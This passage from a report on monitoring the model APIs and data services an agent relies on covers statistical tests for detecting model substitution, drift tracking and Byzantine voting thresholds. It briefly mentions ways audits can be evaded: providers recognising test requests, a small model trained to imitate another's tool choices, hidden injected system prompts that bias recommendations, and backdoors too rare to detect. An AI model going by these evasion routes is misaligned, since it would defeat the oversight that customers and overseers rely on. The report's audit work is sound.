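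*z* = (total surprisal of the reply − expected total) / standard deviation of the total,

where the expected total and the standard deviation are those for text that the model itself would write. Take an artificially simple reply of 30 words in which the model always has two options, a common word with a probability of 90% and a rare one with 10%. The model would use three rare words on average, with a standard deviation of 1.64. A reply with three rare words has a *z* of 0, and one with eight has a *z* of 3.04. The test counts replies with a *z* above 3. The local model would write eight or more rare words in only 0.8% of its replies.

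An honest provider might run the model at a higher temperature, at which the rare word has a probability of 20%. About 24% of its replies would then contain eight or more rare words, and the provider would look dishonest. To prevent this, the test tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero, which is about 1.58 in this example. At that temperature, a reply needs 13 rare words to score above 3, and only 0.3% of the honest provider's replies have that many. If a substitute wrote one reply in ten, the fitted temperature would rise only slightly (in one experiment, it rose from 0.498 to 0.567), so the substitute's replies could still stand out.

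Fitting a temperature does not fully correct for penalties or system prompts, so the threshold has to allow for them. Mei and colleagues ran the local model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulated honest audits with each. For each configuration, they found the count of high scores that an honest audit exceeds at most 5% of the time, then used the largest of these counts as the threshold. For long replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was five, so the test flags an endpoint if at least six of 200 replies score above 3.

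The team tried the test on 26 endpoints run by independent providers. Each served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it and appeared honest, based on its documentation and a short check of its settings. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on any endpoint. To measure how often the test detects substitution, the team mixed real replies from cheaper models into replies from the advertised one. The table shows the results for 200 requests, with the substitute answering 10% of them. Short replies had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

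| Advertised model | Substitute | Power, short replies | Power, long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
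| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

Power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. The other three involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. When that model ran on the developer's own platform and wrote long replies, power was no higher than 7%, even when it answered a quarter of 400 requests. The same model from another provider was much easier to detect, so the way a substitute is served can affect detection as much as which model it is.

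Sending more requests is unlikely to solve this problem, because the threshold grows with the number of requests, at the rate set by the least typical configuration on the list. If a mixture of genuine and substituted replies produces high scores less often than that configuration does, a larger sample only shows more clearly that the endpoint is within the accepted range.

Mei and colleagues also recalibrated adapted versions of the two older tests so that neither would flag any of the legitimate configurations. With short replies and 200 requests, both then had zero power against 10% substitution by the main substitute for each model. The MMD test had received only two replies per prompt from each side instead of its usual ten, but it also had zero power in a separate check with ten, even at 25% substitution. This is probably because changing the temperature or adding a repetition penalty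 shifts the whole distribution of replies more than a small share of substituted replies does. A general test for differences that tolerates the larger shift can't detect the smaller one. These results do not show that the older tests would miss a complete swap.

The list of configurations has to be realistic. When Mei and colleagues removed the five that involve penalties, the false-alarm rate on the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27%. An audit costs at most 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. But the overseer needs the model's weights, because the test uses the probability of every token in the vocabulary. When the test used only the probabilities of the top 20 tokens at each position, which is all that many APIs reveal, its power on long Qwen replies fell from 69% to 8%.

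### Comparing choices of tool

*AgentProv* compares which tools a model picks, rather than the wording of its replies. This suits agents because some services return only the tool call when a model uses a tool. In one of the test's 20 tasks, the user asks for a team meeting on Thursday at 2 p.m., and the model can choose between four calendar tools with different names and identical descriptions. All four are equally good choices, but models have lasting preferences, which the researchers attribute to training.

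The overseer gives each task to the API and the reference 50 times, shuffling the order of the tools. Suppose the reference picks "create_event" in 80% of its replies and "schedule_meeting" in 20%, while the API picks them in 30% and 70%. Each tool's share differs by 0.5, and the squared differences add up to 0.5. The test adds these sums across all tasks, weighting each task equally. It then repeats the calculation 1,000 times, each time randomly reassigning the choices within each task between the API and the reference, and raises an alarm if the real total is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. The statistic is another MMD, with a kernel that counts two replies as similar only if they call the same tool in the same task.

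The researchers compared all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models. The test distinguished the two models in every pair and raised no false alarms when it compared a model with itself. The two older tests also distinguished every pair, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer any one of the three tests.

The difference appeared when the researchers changed only the system prompt. They took five small models and gave each one a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. Since the weights stayed the same, they counted every alarm as false:

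| Added system prompt | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service instructions | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 67% | 53% | 7% |

These rates are rough because so few models were tested, but the gap is large. Added instructions can also cause false alarms when tool choices are compared. In a further experiment with six models, an agent framework's prompt, which included instructions for formatting tool calls, caused two.

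The three tests also gave different results across nine endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter. Model Equality Testing accepted one, the rank-based test two and AgentProv seven. Nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right, so the researchers looked for independent evidence in the token counts used for billing. API replies report how many tokens the request contained, and if this number is consistently higher than the customer's own count, the provider has probably added text. Five of the nine endpoints reported extra tokens, from one to 25. AgentProv accepted four of those five, and at least one of the older tests rejected each of the four, as one would expect if added text had caused the rejections. All three tests rejected the fifth, which had 25 extra tokens. They also rejected one endpoint with no extra tokens, which makes a different or altered model more plausible there.

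The test squares the differences it measures, so it quickly loses sensitivity when a provider substitutes only some replies. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o for some replies, the test raised an alarm if 40% of replies were genuine but not if half were. An audit also takes 1,000 requests and repeats each task 50 times, so a provider that suspects it is being audited could learn to recognise the requests. A small model trained to imitate a larger one's choices on 48 tasks passed the test on those tasks but failed on 12 others, so keeping some tasks private helps here too.

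### Resellers of proprietary models

The rank-based test and API-TAIL both need the model's weights, so neither can check a reseller of GPT or Claude. AgentProv can, because it uses the developer's API as the reference. In a trial with nine OpenAI models, it accepted the OpenRouter version of each one and told all 36 pairs of different models apart.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler and cheaper test of this kind. It asks a model to pick an item from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models tend to pick some items more often than others, and which items these are varies by model. The audit sends five such prompts to the reseller 50 times each and compares how often each item is picked with the counts from 1,000 stored replies per prompt from the developer. It runs a chi-squared test on each prompt, then combines the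 five p-values so that one very small value can outweigh the others, because some prompts don't separate a given pair of models.

The team tested all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 recent models with another. For most pairs the average p-value was between 0.001 and 0.0001, and for the hardest pair it was about 0.005. For the four models the team examined in more detail, over 99.5% of decisions were correct. An audit of these four cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus at most 96 cents for a set of stored replies. Those replies are useful only until the developer changes the model, so the overseer has to collect new ones after every announced update.

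The stored replies can also help estimate how often a reseller substitutes another model. Suppose the genuine model picks the number 7 in 80% of its replies, a suspected substitute in 20%, and the reseller's endpoint in 65%. If the substitute answers a share π of requests, then 0.8(1 − π) + 0.2π = 0.65, which gives π = 25%. Miao and colleagues do this with all the prompts and candidate models at once, choosing the mix of models that makes the observed counts most probable. They have tried this only in simulations. The method also assumes that the reseller substitutes test requests as often as ordinary ones, which would not hold if the reseller recognised the test.

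Like the older tests, this one can flag a genuine model if the reseller has changed its settings. How often this happens depends on the model and the setting.

| Test | Replies from the API | Work on the reference | Needs the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 200 to 250 per test, ten tests per verdict | The same number of replies | No |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 | 10,000 replies, all scored | Yes |
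| API-TAIL | 200 | Scoring of the API's replies, after a one-off calibration | Yes |
| AgentProv | 1,000 | 1,000 replies | No |
| Miao and colleagues' test | 250 | 5,000 replies, reusable | No |

### What counts as honest serving

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* ranks its own test above MMD, *API-TAIL* gives both of them zero power, and *AgentProv* finds that both accuse honest providers more often than not. Each paper's own method comes out ahead, and some of this is due to different sample sizes and small adaptations of the rival tests. But the papers also disagree about which changes a test ought to flag:

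| Provider's change | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | API-TAIL | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different temperature | Fault | Fault | Honest | Not tested |
| Added system prompt | Fault | Fault | Honest if it is a common default | Honest |
| 4-bit weights | Fault | Fault | One format honest, another set apart | No clear position |

The paper on the rank-based test treats sensitivity to temperature as an advantage, because a customer who sets the temperature is entitled to get it. *API-TAIL* instead treats any reasonable temperature as honest, since providers rarely document their choice. An alarm caused by temperature therefore counts towards a test's power in the first paper's experiments but would count as a false alarm in the second's, so the same test can do well in one paper and badly in the other.

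Customers differ on whether an added system prompt matters. A researcher who wants to know whether a gateway runs the right weights would consider an alarm about "You are a helpful assistant." false. The purchasing company's list of promises, however, requires its gateway to forward requests unchanged, so any added prompt is a breach, and it might be a harmful one. If the gateway added "If two suppliers are similar, recommend Acme.", this could change which supplier gets the order without changing which calendar tool the model prefers, so AgentProv would probably accept the endpoint. A test that compares wording would be more likely to raise an alarm, but it might do the same for the harmless sentence. Counting tokens takes very little effort and could show that the gateway had added text, unless the gateway also falsified the count, but the company would still have to ask what the text was.

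*Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of companies that run models for others, marks down a provider for selling a quantized model under the ordinary name if the outputs are materially different and the price page doesn't mention the quantization. It does not mark down a provider that sells the model under a label such as "FP8" or "Turbo". This rule fits the idea of a silent fault, and an overseer can use it to decide which configurations to accept. The list should include whatever the provider has disclosed or the contract allows, and leave out what the provider has promised not to do. If a contract fixes the temperature and rules out added prompts, for example, the overseer can drop those variations from the calibration. A shorter list usually lowers the test's threshold and increases its power.

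Mei and colleagues tested one Qwen endpoint whose provider documents that it adds its own system prompt. Their test flagged the endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, even though their list included a default system prompt. Adding the provider's actual prompt to the list might have prevented these flags. A customer who accepted the provider's terms would have to do this, if the provider is willing to reveal the prompt.

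### When a difference matters

An alarm from any of these tests means that the API's replies differ from the reference's, not that they are worse. Gao and colleagues compared endpoints' MMD with their accuracy on a set of programming problems. A larger MMD tended to go with a larger gap in accuracy, but MMD explained only 39% of the variation.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker connection in *Ventor-QTest*. They compared seven services offering a DeepSeek model, including the official API, by how often each gave particular one-token answers to 12 fixed prompts. The official API matched its own reference, and all six outside services differed from that reference. How much a service differed had little detectable relation to its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Seven services are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and short questions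 may not reveal the harm.

Degraded service may harm agents more than these questions suggest, because one bad step can spoil a long task. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured how far each service deviated from the reference on 20 long texts. The service with the largest deviations passed 83% of the programming tasks that required the least model output and 14% of those that required the most. But longer tasks are harder for any service, and this one did not fall steadily further behind the comparison service as tasks got longer. The researchers also took the two measurements at different times, so they describe a link between deviation and task failure only as possible.

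The purchasing company can test whether a difference matters for its own work by sending its private known-answer probes to both the flagged endpoint and the reference. If both compare suppliers equally well, the company has less reason to stop using the service immediately, though it may still have a complaint about a broken promise.

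## Watching a component for change over time

Most search engines, price databases and models bought directly from their developers have no trusted copy to check against. For these, the overseer can save a component's replies while it is working well and compare later replies with them.

This method detects changes whether or not they are harmful, so an upgrade can trigger an alarm as easily as a downgrade. A component that was already bad when the overseer saved the baseline replies will pass for as long as it stays equally bad, so the overseer should send known-answer probes before saving a baseline.

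### Change or decline: GPT-4 in 2023

People easily confuse the two, as they did in an early dispute over GPT-4. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's model. For the first version of the paper, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. The June version did much worse, and some users took this as proof that the model was declining.

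*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the paper, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. The March version had almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so the reply concluded that the two versions were equally bad at the task.

In the revised paper, half of the 1,000 numbers are composite, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two tests probably gave different results because they used different kinds of composites. The reply used only products of two primes above 30, which make up about one in twenty composites of that size. Most of the paper's composites have a small factor such as 2 or 3, which the March version of GPT-4 could often find.

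Most of the fall came from a change in how GPT-4 followed instructions. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version usually gave just the answer, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. When Chen and colleagues left out that instruction, accuracy only fell from 59.6% to 51.0%. GPT-4 did get better at questions that require combining several facts. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to tell in general whether the models were improving or declining.

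Both sides agree that GPT-4's behaviour changed, and the reply points out that this alone can break software built around the old behaviour. But OpenAI offered the two versions under separate dates, so the change was not silent.

### Log-probability tracking

Running a benchmark every day gets expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a far cheaper test that needs only one token of output per request.

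Some APIs return log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely next tokens. They carry much more information than the chosen token alone, because they also show how probable the alternatives were. Fine-tuning or quantization usually alters all of a model's weights, so log probabilities can reveal the change even on a prompt unrelated to it.

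The overseer sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the log probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the overseer repeats the request ten times and averages the values for each token. Some time later, the overseer does the same again. Suppose the averages are:

| Next token | First batch | Second batch | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.40 | −0.46 | 0.06 |
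| "A" | −1.60 | −1.48 | 0.12 |
| "It" | −2.80 | −2.83 | 0.03 |

The average shift is 0.07. A permutation test, as in Model Equality Testing, shows how often chance alone would produce a shift that large.

To measure how small a change the test can detect, the team built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, adding random noise to its weights or removing some of them. The team used it to compare three methods on five small open-weight models. The score in the table is the probability that a method gives a larger value when comparing an altered model with the original than when comparing the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5.

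| Method | Score | Cost of testing hourly for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are at GPT-4.1's prices. The algebra questions scored close enough that the difference could be chance, but they cost over 2,000 times as much. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one training conversation. It could also detect the removal of about one weight in 1,000, whereas Model Equality Testing became reliable only when half the weights were gone. All three methods had trouble detecting low-rank fine-tuning, a cheaper kind that changes the weights far less.

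The team then tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial, because the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, as if the provider had only altered how its software turns the model's output into text. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

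Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on the gateway OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Providers can also block the test by refusing very short replies, and OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter in September 2025. The prompt "x" can also miss some changes. A gateway that shortens long conversations would still forward it unchanged, and nothing in it would trigger a safeguard aimed at certain topics.

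### Border inputs

Most APIs return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", which are prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick the most probable token. When two are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences decide between them, so the same request sometimes returns one and sometimes the other.

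Suppose the prompt "qz" makes a model begin its reply with "The" in 26 of 50 requests and with "A" in the other 24. The provider then fine-tunes the model, which makes "A" slightly more probable. Nobody would notice in ordinary use, but at temperature zero the model now picks "A" almost every time. The next day, the overseer sends the prompt three times and gets "A" each time.

An unchanged model would give three identical answers to a border input about a quarter of the time, so that result on one input is weak evidence of a change. If the overseer has five border inputs, an unchanged model would give three identical answers to all five only about once in 1,000 tests. To measure the size of a shift, the researchers take half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies. For "qz" that is half of (0.52 + 0.52), or 0.52. They average this distance over all the prompts.

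The researchers found border inputs by trial and error, sending each endpoint very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but computers store numbers with limited precision, which turns many near-ties into exact ones.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, border inputs scored 0.9 at about $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, run at temperature zero, scored 0.88 at $67 a year. Border inputs still scored 0.87 when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning.

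The team also tested 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days. It counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. Eight endpoints changed. Together AI's public changelog explained one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a newer, larger model. The other seven changes have no confirmed explanation.

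A border input is useful only while the model stays the same, so the overseer may need to find new ones after each change. The method also can't be used cheaply if a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the overseer never sees the first token. A test with 15 requests a day suits changes that affect every request. The paper mentions bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and at their worst affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, only two or three of the 15 requests would have been affected on average.

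### The trap of repeated testing

Both methods are cheap enough to run every hour, but frequent testing causes more false alarms. If a healthy component has a 5% chance of failing each weekly test, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or 93%, and the overseer should expect two or three. Testing 189 endpoints every hour at the same threshold would produce over 200 false alarms a day. The first of the two live studies avoided this by reporting a change only when the shift was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

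The overseer can tighten the threshold for each weekly test to 0.1%, which keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm at about 5%. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% then takes about 160 probes a week instead of 70. Alternatively, the overseer can repeat every failed test with new requests and raise an alarm only if both fail, which reduces the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 12%.

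These figures assume the tests are independent. If every test uses the same saved replies and those happen to be unusual, a healthy component may fail week after week. Saving more replies makes this less likely.

### The cumulative-sum chart

Testing each week separately also ignores information from earlier weeks. A component that scores slightly low for six weeks in a row may pass every test, although six low scores in a row would be unlikely by chance. The cumulative-sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up these small deviations.

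Suppose the overseer sends a model API 200 known-answer probes a week. Its healthy average is 90%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Each week the overseer works out how many standard deviations the score is below 90, subtracts an allowance of 0.5, and adds the result to a running sum. If the sum would fall below zero, the overseer sets it to zero:

*S*<sub>new</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>old</sub> + (90 − score)/2 − 0.5).

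The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up. It is usually half the shift that the overseer wants to catch, so 0.5 suits a fall of one standard deviation. The overseer raises an alarm when the sum passes 5. In this invented series, the model gets worse after week 5:

| Week | Score | Standard deviations below 90 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 89% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 92% | −1.0 | 0 |
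| 4 | 88% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 87% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 88% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 86% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 88% | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 87% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 11 | 86% | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The alarm comes in week 11. An ordinary control chart, which reacts only to a single score more than three standard deviations from the average, would have missed the change because no score fell below 84%. The sum was last at zero in week 5, which suggests the trouble began around then. The average score since then, 87%, is an estimate of the new level.

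The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the average number of tests each chart takes to raise an alarm. The cumulative-sum chart here has two sums, one for falls and one for rises.

| Shift in the average | Ordinary chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 tests | 465 tests |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
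| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With weekly tests, the cumulative-sum chart gives a false alarm about once in nine years and detects a drop of one standard deviation in about ten weeks, compared with ten months for the ordinary chart. The ordinary chart is slightly faster for large shifts, so many people use both. After a provider says it has fixed a fault, the overseer can start the sum at 2.5 instead of zero. If the fix didn't work and the scores are still one standard deviation low, the alarm comes after about six tests instead of ten.

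The chart depends on an accurate baseline. If the healthy average was 89% but the overseer assumed it was 90%, the scores would average half a standard deviation below the baseline. The chart would then give a false alarm after about 38 weeks on average.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A cumulative-sum chart will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Some sequential tests instead limit the chance of ever giving one, even if the overseer checks after every reply. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

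Suppose a healthy component answers 90% of probes correctly and the overseer starts with an imaginary $1. Each wrong answer doubles the money, and each right answer multiplies it by 8/9. While the component is healthy, the bet is fair, because 10% × 2 + 90% × 8/9 = 1. By Ville's inequality, money in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The overseer can raise an alarm at $20 and keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, no matter how long the test runs.

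If the component gets 20 of the first 100 probes wrong, the overseer has about $85, but if it gets 10 wrong, the overseer has about 2.5 cents. The test therefore reacts more slowly to a fault that begins after a long healthy period. If accuracy fell to 80% when the overseer had 2.5 cents, getting back to $1 would take about 80 more probes on average. The cumulative-sum chart avoids this delay by never letting its sum fall below zero, but it does not keep the lifelong limit on false alarms.

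*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a small neural network to choose the bets. A program scores the old and new models' replies for some property, such as toxicity, and the network learns from earlier replies which scores distinguish the two models. The overseer can also set a tolerance, which reduces the winnings from each bet so that small differences don't trigger an alarm.

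In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each along the way. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 version closest to the original nearly 80% of the time, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. The test isn't designed to find rare faults, such as a backdoor triggered by one secret phrase. It also needs the old model's reply to each prompt, so a customer who can no longer reach that model would need to have saved many replies beforehand.

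*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to comparisons over time. Its monitor sends 800 short requests in each round, compares the replies with a baseline and combines the evidence from all rounds so far. In trials, it detected a new model, new serving software and quantization in the first round after the change, but took 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

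### When the software or hardware changes

An alarm can have causes other than a change to the model. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged an endpoint run by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

New hardware can change a model's replies because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 twice, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The order depends partly on the hardware, the software and the number of requests the provider processes together in a batch, which can vary from minute to minute with the load. A small difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything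 after that token may then be different.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that replacing the part of the serving software that computes the model's attention to earlier text altered the replies to 39–55% of prompts. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the serving software could significantly alter benchmark scores even with no random sampling, though the effect depended strongly on the model.

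Most of these differences have no consistent direction, but some make answers noticeably worse. *The Silent Hyperparameter* describes a small reasoning model that scored 78.47% on school mathematics in a standard program and 61.87% in Ollama, with the same weights and hardware. Much of the gap came from Ollama's hidden defaults, which added an extra token at the start of each prompt and penalised repetition. The repetition penalty disrupts step-by-step reasoning. Removing the token raised accuracy by 7 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 12. An alarm with an innocent explanation is still worth following up with known-answer probes, because a customer would have received worse answers here even though nobody intended it.

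It also helps to collect the baseline over several days and at different hours, so that it includes the normal effects of load and routing. On one DeepInfra endpoint, nearly every round of the Stability Monitor triggered an alarm, which could reflect constant variation in the service more than a long series of updates. *The Silent Hyperparameter* recommends that providers attach to each reply a system fingerprint, a code that changes whenever the serving setup does. An overseer who records these codes can check whether an alarm coincided with a change, as long as the provider reports them honestly.

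### A change in the component or in the work

Many overseers watch the quality of everyday results, which can fall because the agent's work has become harder. Suppose the model API answers 95% of short price comparisons correctly and 75% of questions about long contracts. In March, 80% of the purchasing agent's requests are price comparisons and the rest are about long contracts, so overall accuracy is 91%. In April the company renews its contracts, and the share of price comparisons drops to 40%. Overall accuracy falls to 83%, even though the API hasn't changed.

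The overseer can check this by weighting April's accuracy on each type of request by that type's share of requests in March. If the overall accuracy is again 91%, the change in mix explains the whole fall. If accuracy on price comparisons has dropped to 85%, either the component has changed or the comparisons have become harder.

Replaying a fixed set of old requests distinguishes these two cases. If accuracy on the old requests is steady, the new work is probably harder. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) also warns of a more gradual change, in which the model's answers get worse because its prompts grow longer over time. An agent that adds every past order to its prompt could cause this itself. The paper estimates that such drift takes from a day to several weeks to detect, and that counting error messages will not reveal it.

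*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists other places where a change can begin, including the retrieval system, the tools and users' feedback. To narrow down the source, the overseer can replay the old requests twice, once through the whole agent and once directly to the model API with the saved prompts and tool results. If only the whole agent's results get worse, the fault is probably in the agent software, as in the Claude Code episode, or in another component besides the model.

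Replays are less useful for the price database, because its correct answers are supposed to change. If the prices are reliably dated, the overseer can instead track the age of those the database returns. When the database updates every price daily, the average age stays at about half a day. If the feed stops updating, the average rises by one day every day, and a cumulative-sum chart would raise an alarm almost immediately.

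## Asking several services and comparing their answers

Tracking the age of prices works only if the database dates them accurately. An overseer who can't rely on those dates can send the same query to several databases and compare the answers. The number of databases needed depends on what the company wants to learn and how badly a faulty one might behave.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave the most pessimistic assumption about behaviour its name. It compares unreliable computers to generals camped around a city, who can communicate only by messenger and must agree on whether to attack. Some may be traitors, and a traitor can do anything, including telling one general "attack" and another "retreat". A component with a Byzantine fault can also do anything, though the fault need not be malicious, and a rule that holds up against any behaviour also holds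 up against a frozen price feed.

In what follows, *f* is the largest number of faulty services that the company wants to withstand.

### Detecting a fault with *f* + 1 databases

Suppose at most one database is faulty and healthy databases all return the current price. The company asks two of them. If both return $131, the price is right, because at least one of the two is healthy. If one returns $118 and the other $131, the company knows that one is faulty but not which.

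More generally, if at most *f* databases are faulty, any *f* + 1 of them include at least one healthy one, so a unanimous answer is right and any disagreement means at least one of them is faulty.

### Finding the right price with 2*f* + 1

A third database breaks the tie. If the replies are $118, $131 and $131, the company's software can accept $131, because a single faulty database can't produce both matching replies. To withstand two faults, the company needs five databases. With only four, two faulty ones could both return $118 and tie the vote. In general, withstanding up to *f* faults takes 2*f* + 1 databases, so that at least *f* + 1 healthy ones can outvote the rest.

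Only one program receives the prices, so a faulty database can't mislead by sending different prices to different parties. But the company has to be able to trust that program. The program should accept a price only when *f* + 1 databases return it, where *f* is the maximum number that could be faulty. A majority of the replies so far is not enough. If two of the five databases have answered and both returned $118, they may be the two faulty ones.

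The threshold holds as long as no more than *f* databases are faulty. How likely that is depends on whether they fail independently.

### Agreeing without a trusted vote counter takes 3*f* + 1

Now suppose the price database has three copies, A, B and C, on machines run by different firms, and each copy serves its own customers. When a supplier raises a price, A receives the new price and sends it to B and C. All healthy copies must record the same price, and if A is healthy, it must be the price A sent. Because A might be faulty, B and C also send each other the price they received from A.

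Copy B could then face either of these situations:

- *C is faulty.* A sends $131 to both B and C, but C tells B that A sent $118.
- *A is faulty.* A sends $131 to B and $118 to C, and C truthfully tells B that A sent $118.

B receives the same messages whether A or C is faulty. It must record $131 when C is faulty, so it must also record $131 when A is faulty. By the same argument, C, which received $118 from A and a report of $131 from B, must record $118. So when A is faulty, the two healthy copies record different prices, whatever rule they follow. Lamport and colleagues give the same argument but warn readers to be "very suspicious" of such informal reasoning and refer them to a rigorous proof in an earlier paper.

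A fourth copy, D, solves the problem. A sends the price to B, C and D, each of them forwards the price it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values it now holds. If A is healthy and D is faulty, B holds $131 from A, $131 from C and a false price from D, so it records $131. If A is faulty and sends out $118, $125 and $131, the other three copies are healthy and forward these prices unchanged, so all three hold the same list. The list has no majority, but the copies will still agree if they all use the same fixed rule, such as taking the middle price, $125. That price may well be wrong, because when the source of a price is faulty, the procedure guarantees only that the healthy copies agree.

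A system needs seven copies to withstand two faulty ones. If six were enough, three machines could run two copies each and withstand one faulty machine, because it would corrupt only two copies. But three machines cannot withstand one fault, so six copies are too few.

Accepting approximate agreement doesn't reduce the number of copies needed. Lamport and colleagues prove that more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal even if they only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. With unforgeable signatures, three copies are enough, because if A signs two different prices, B and C can show each other the signed messages and see that A is faulty.

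| What the company or the copies need | One fault | Two faults | *f* faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| To detect that some database is wrong | 2 | 3 | *f* + 1 |
| To find the right price, with one trusted program counting votes | 3 | 5 | 2*f* + 1 |
| To agree among themselves, without signatures | 4 | 7 | 3*f* + 1 |

One system can use two of these thresholds at once. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, by Yin, Martin and colleagues, describes a system in which one group of machines agrees on the order of requests and another carries them out. The second group can work correctly if fewer than half of its machines are faulty, while the first needs fewer than a third to be faulty.

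The company buying chairs can usually stay with 2*f* + 1 databases. If it had agents in several offices that all had to use the same price, one overseer could query the databases and send every office the result. If each office queried them separately, a faulty database could return $118 to one office and $131 to another.

### Making real answers comparable

In practice, healthy services seldom give identical answers. The voting thresholds are based on the assumption that they do, so the overseer has to remove harmless differences before counting votes.

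The questions have to match, so each database should receive the same product code, quantity and delivery region at nearly the same time. Lamport and colleagues point out that two processors reading a clock as it advances can get different times even if the clock works perfectly. Likewise, if a supplier changes a price at noon, databases queried at 11:59 and 12:01 can disagree even though both are working correctly.

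The next step is to normalise the replies, or put them into one form. "$131", "131.00 USD before tax" and "$1,310 per box of ten" are all the same price per chair. A short program can do this, and it should reject a reply whose unit or currency is missing rather than guess.

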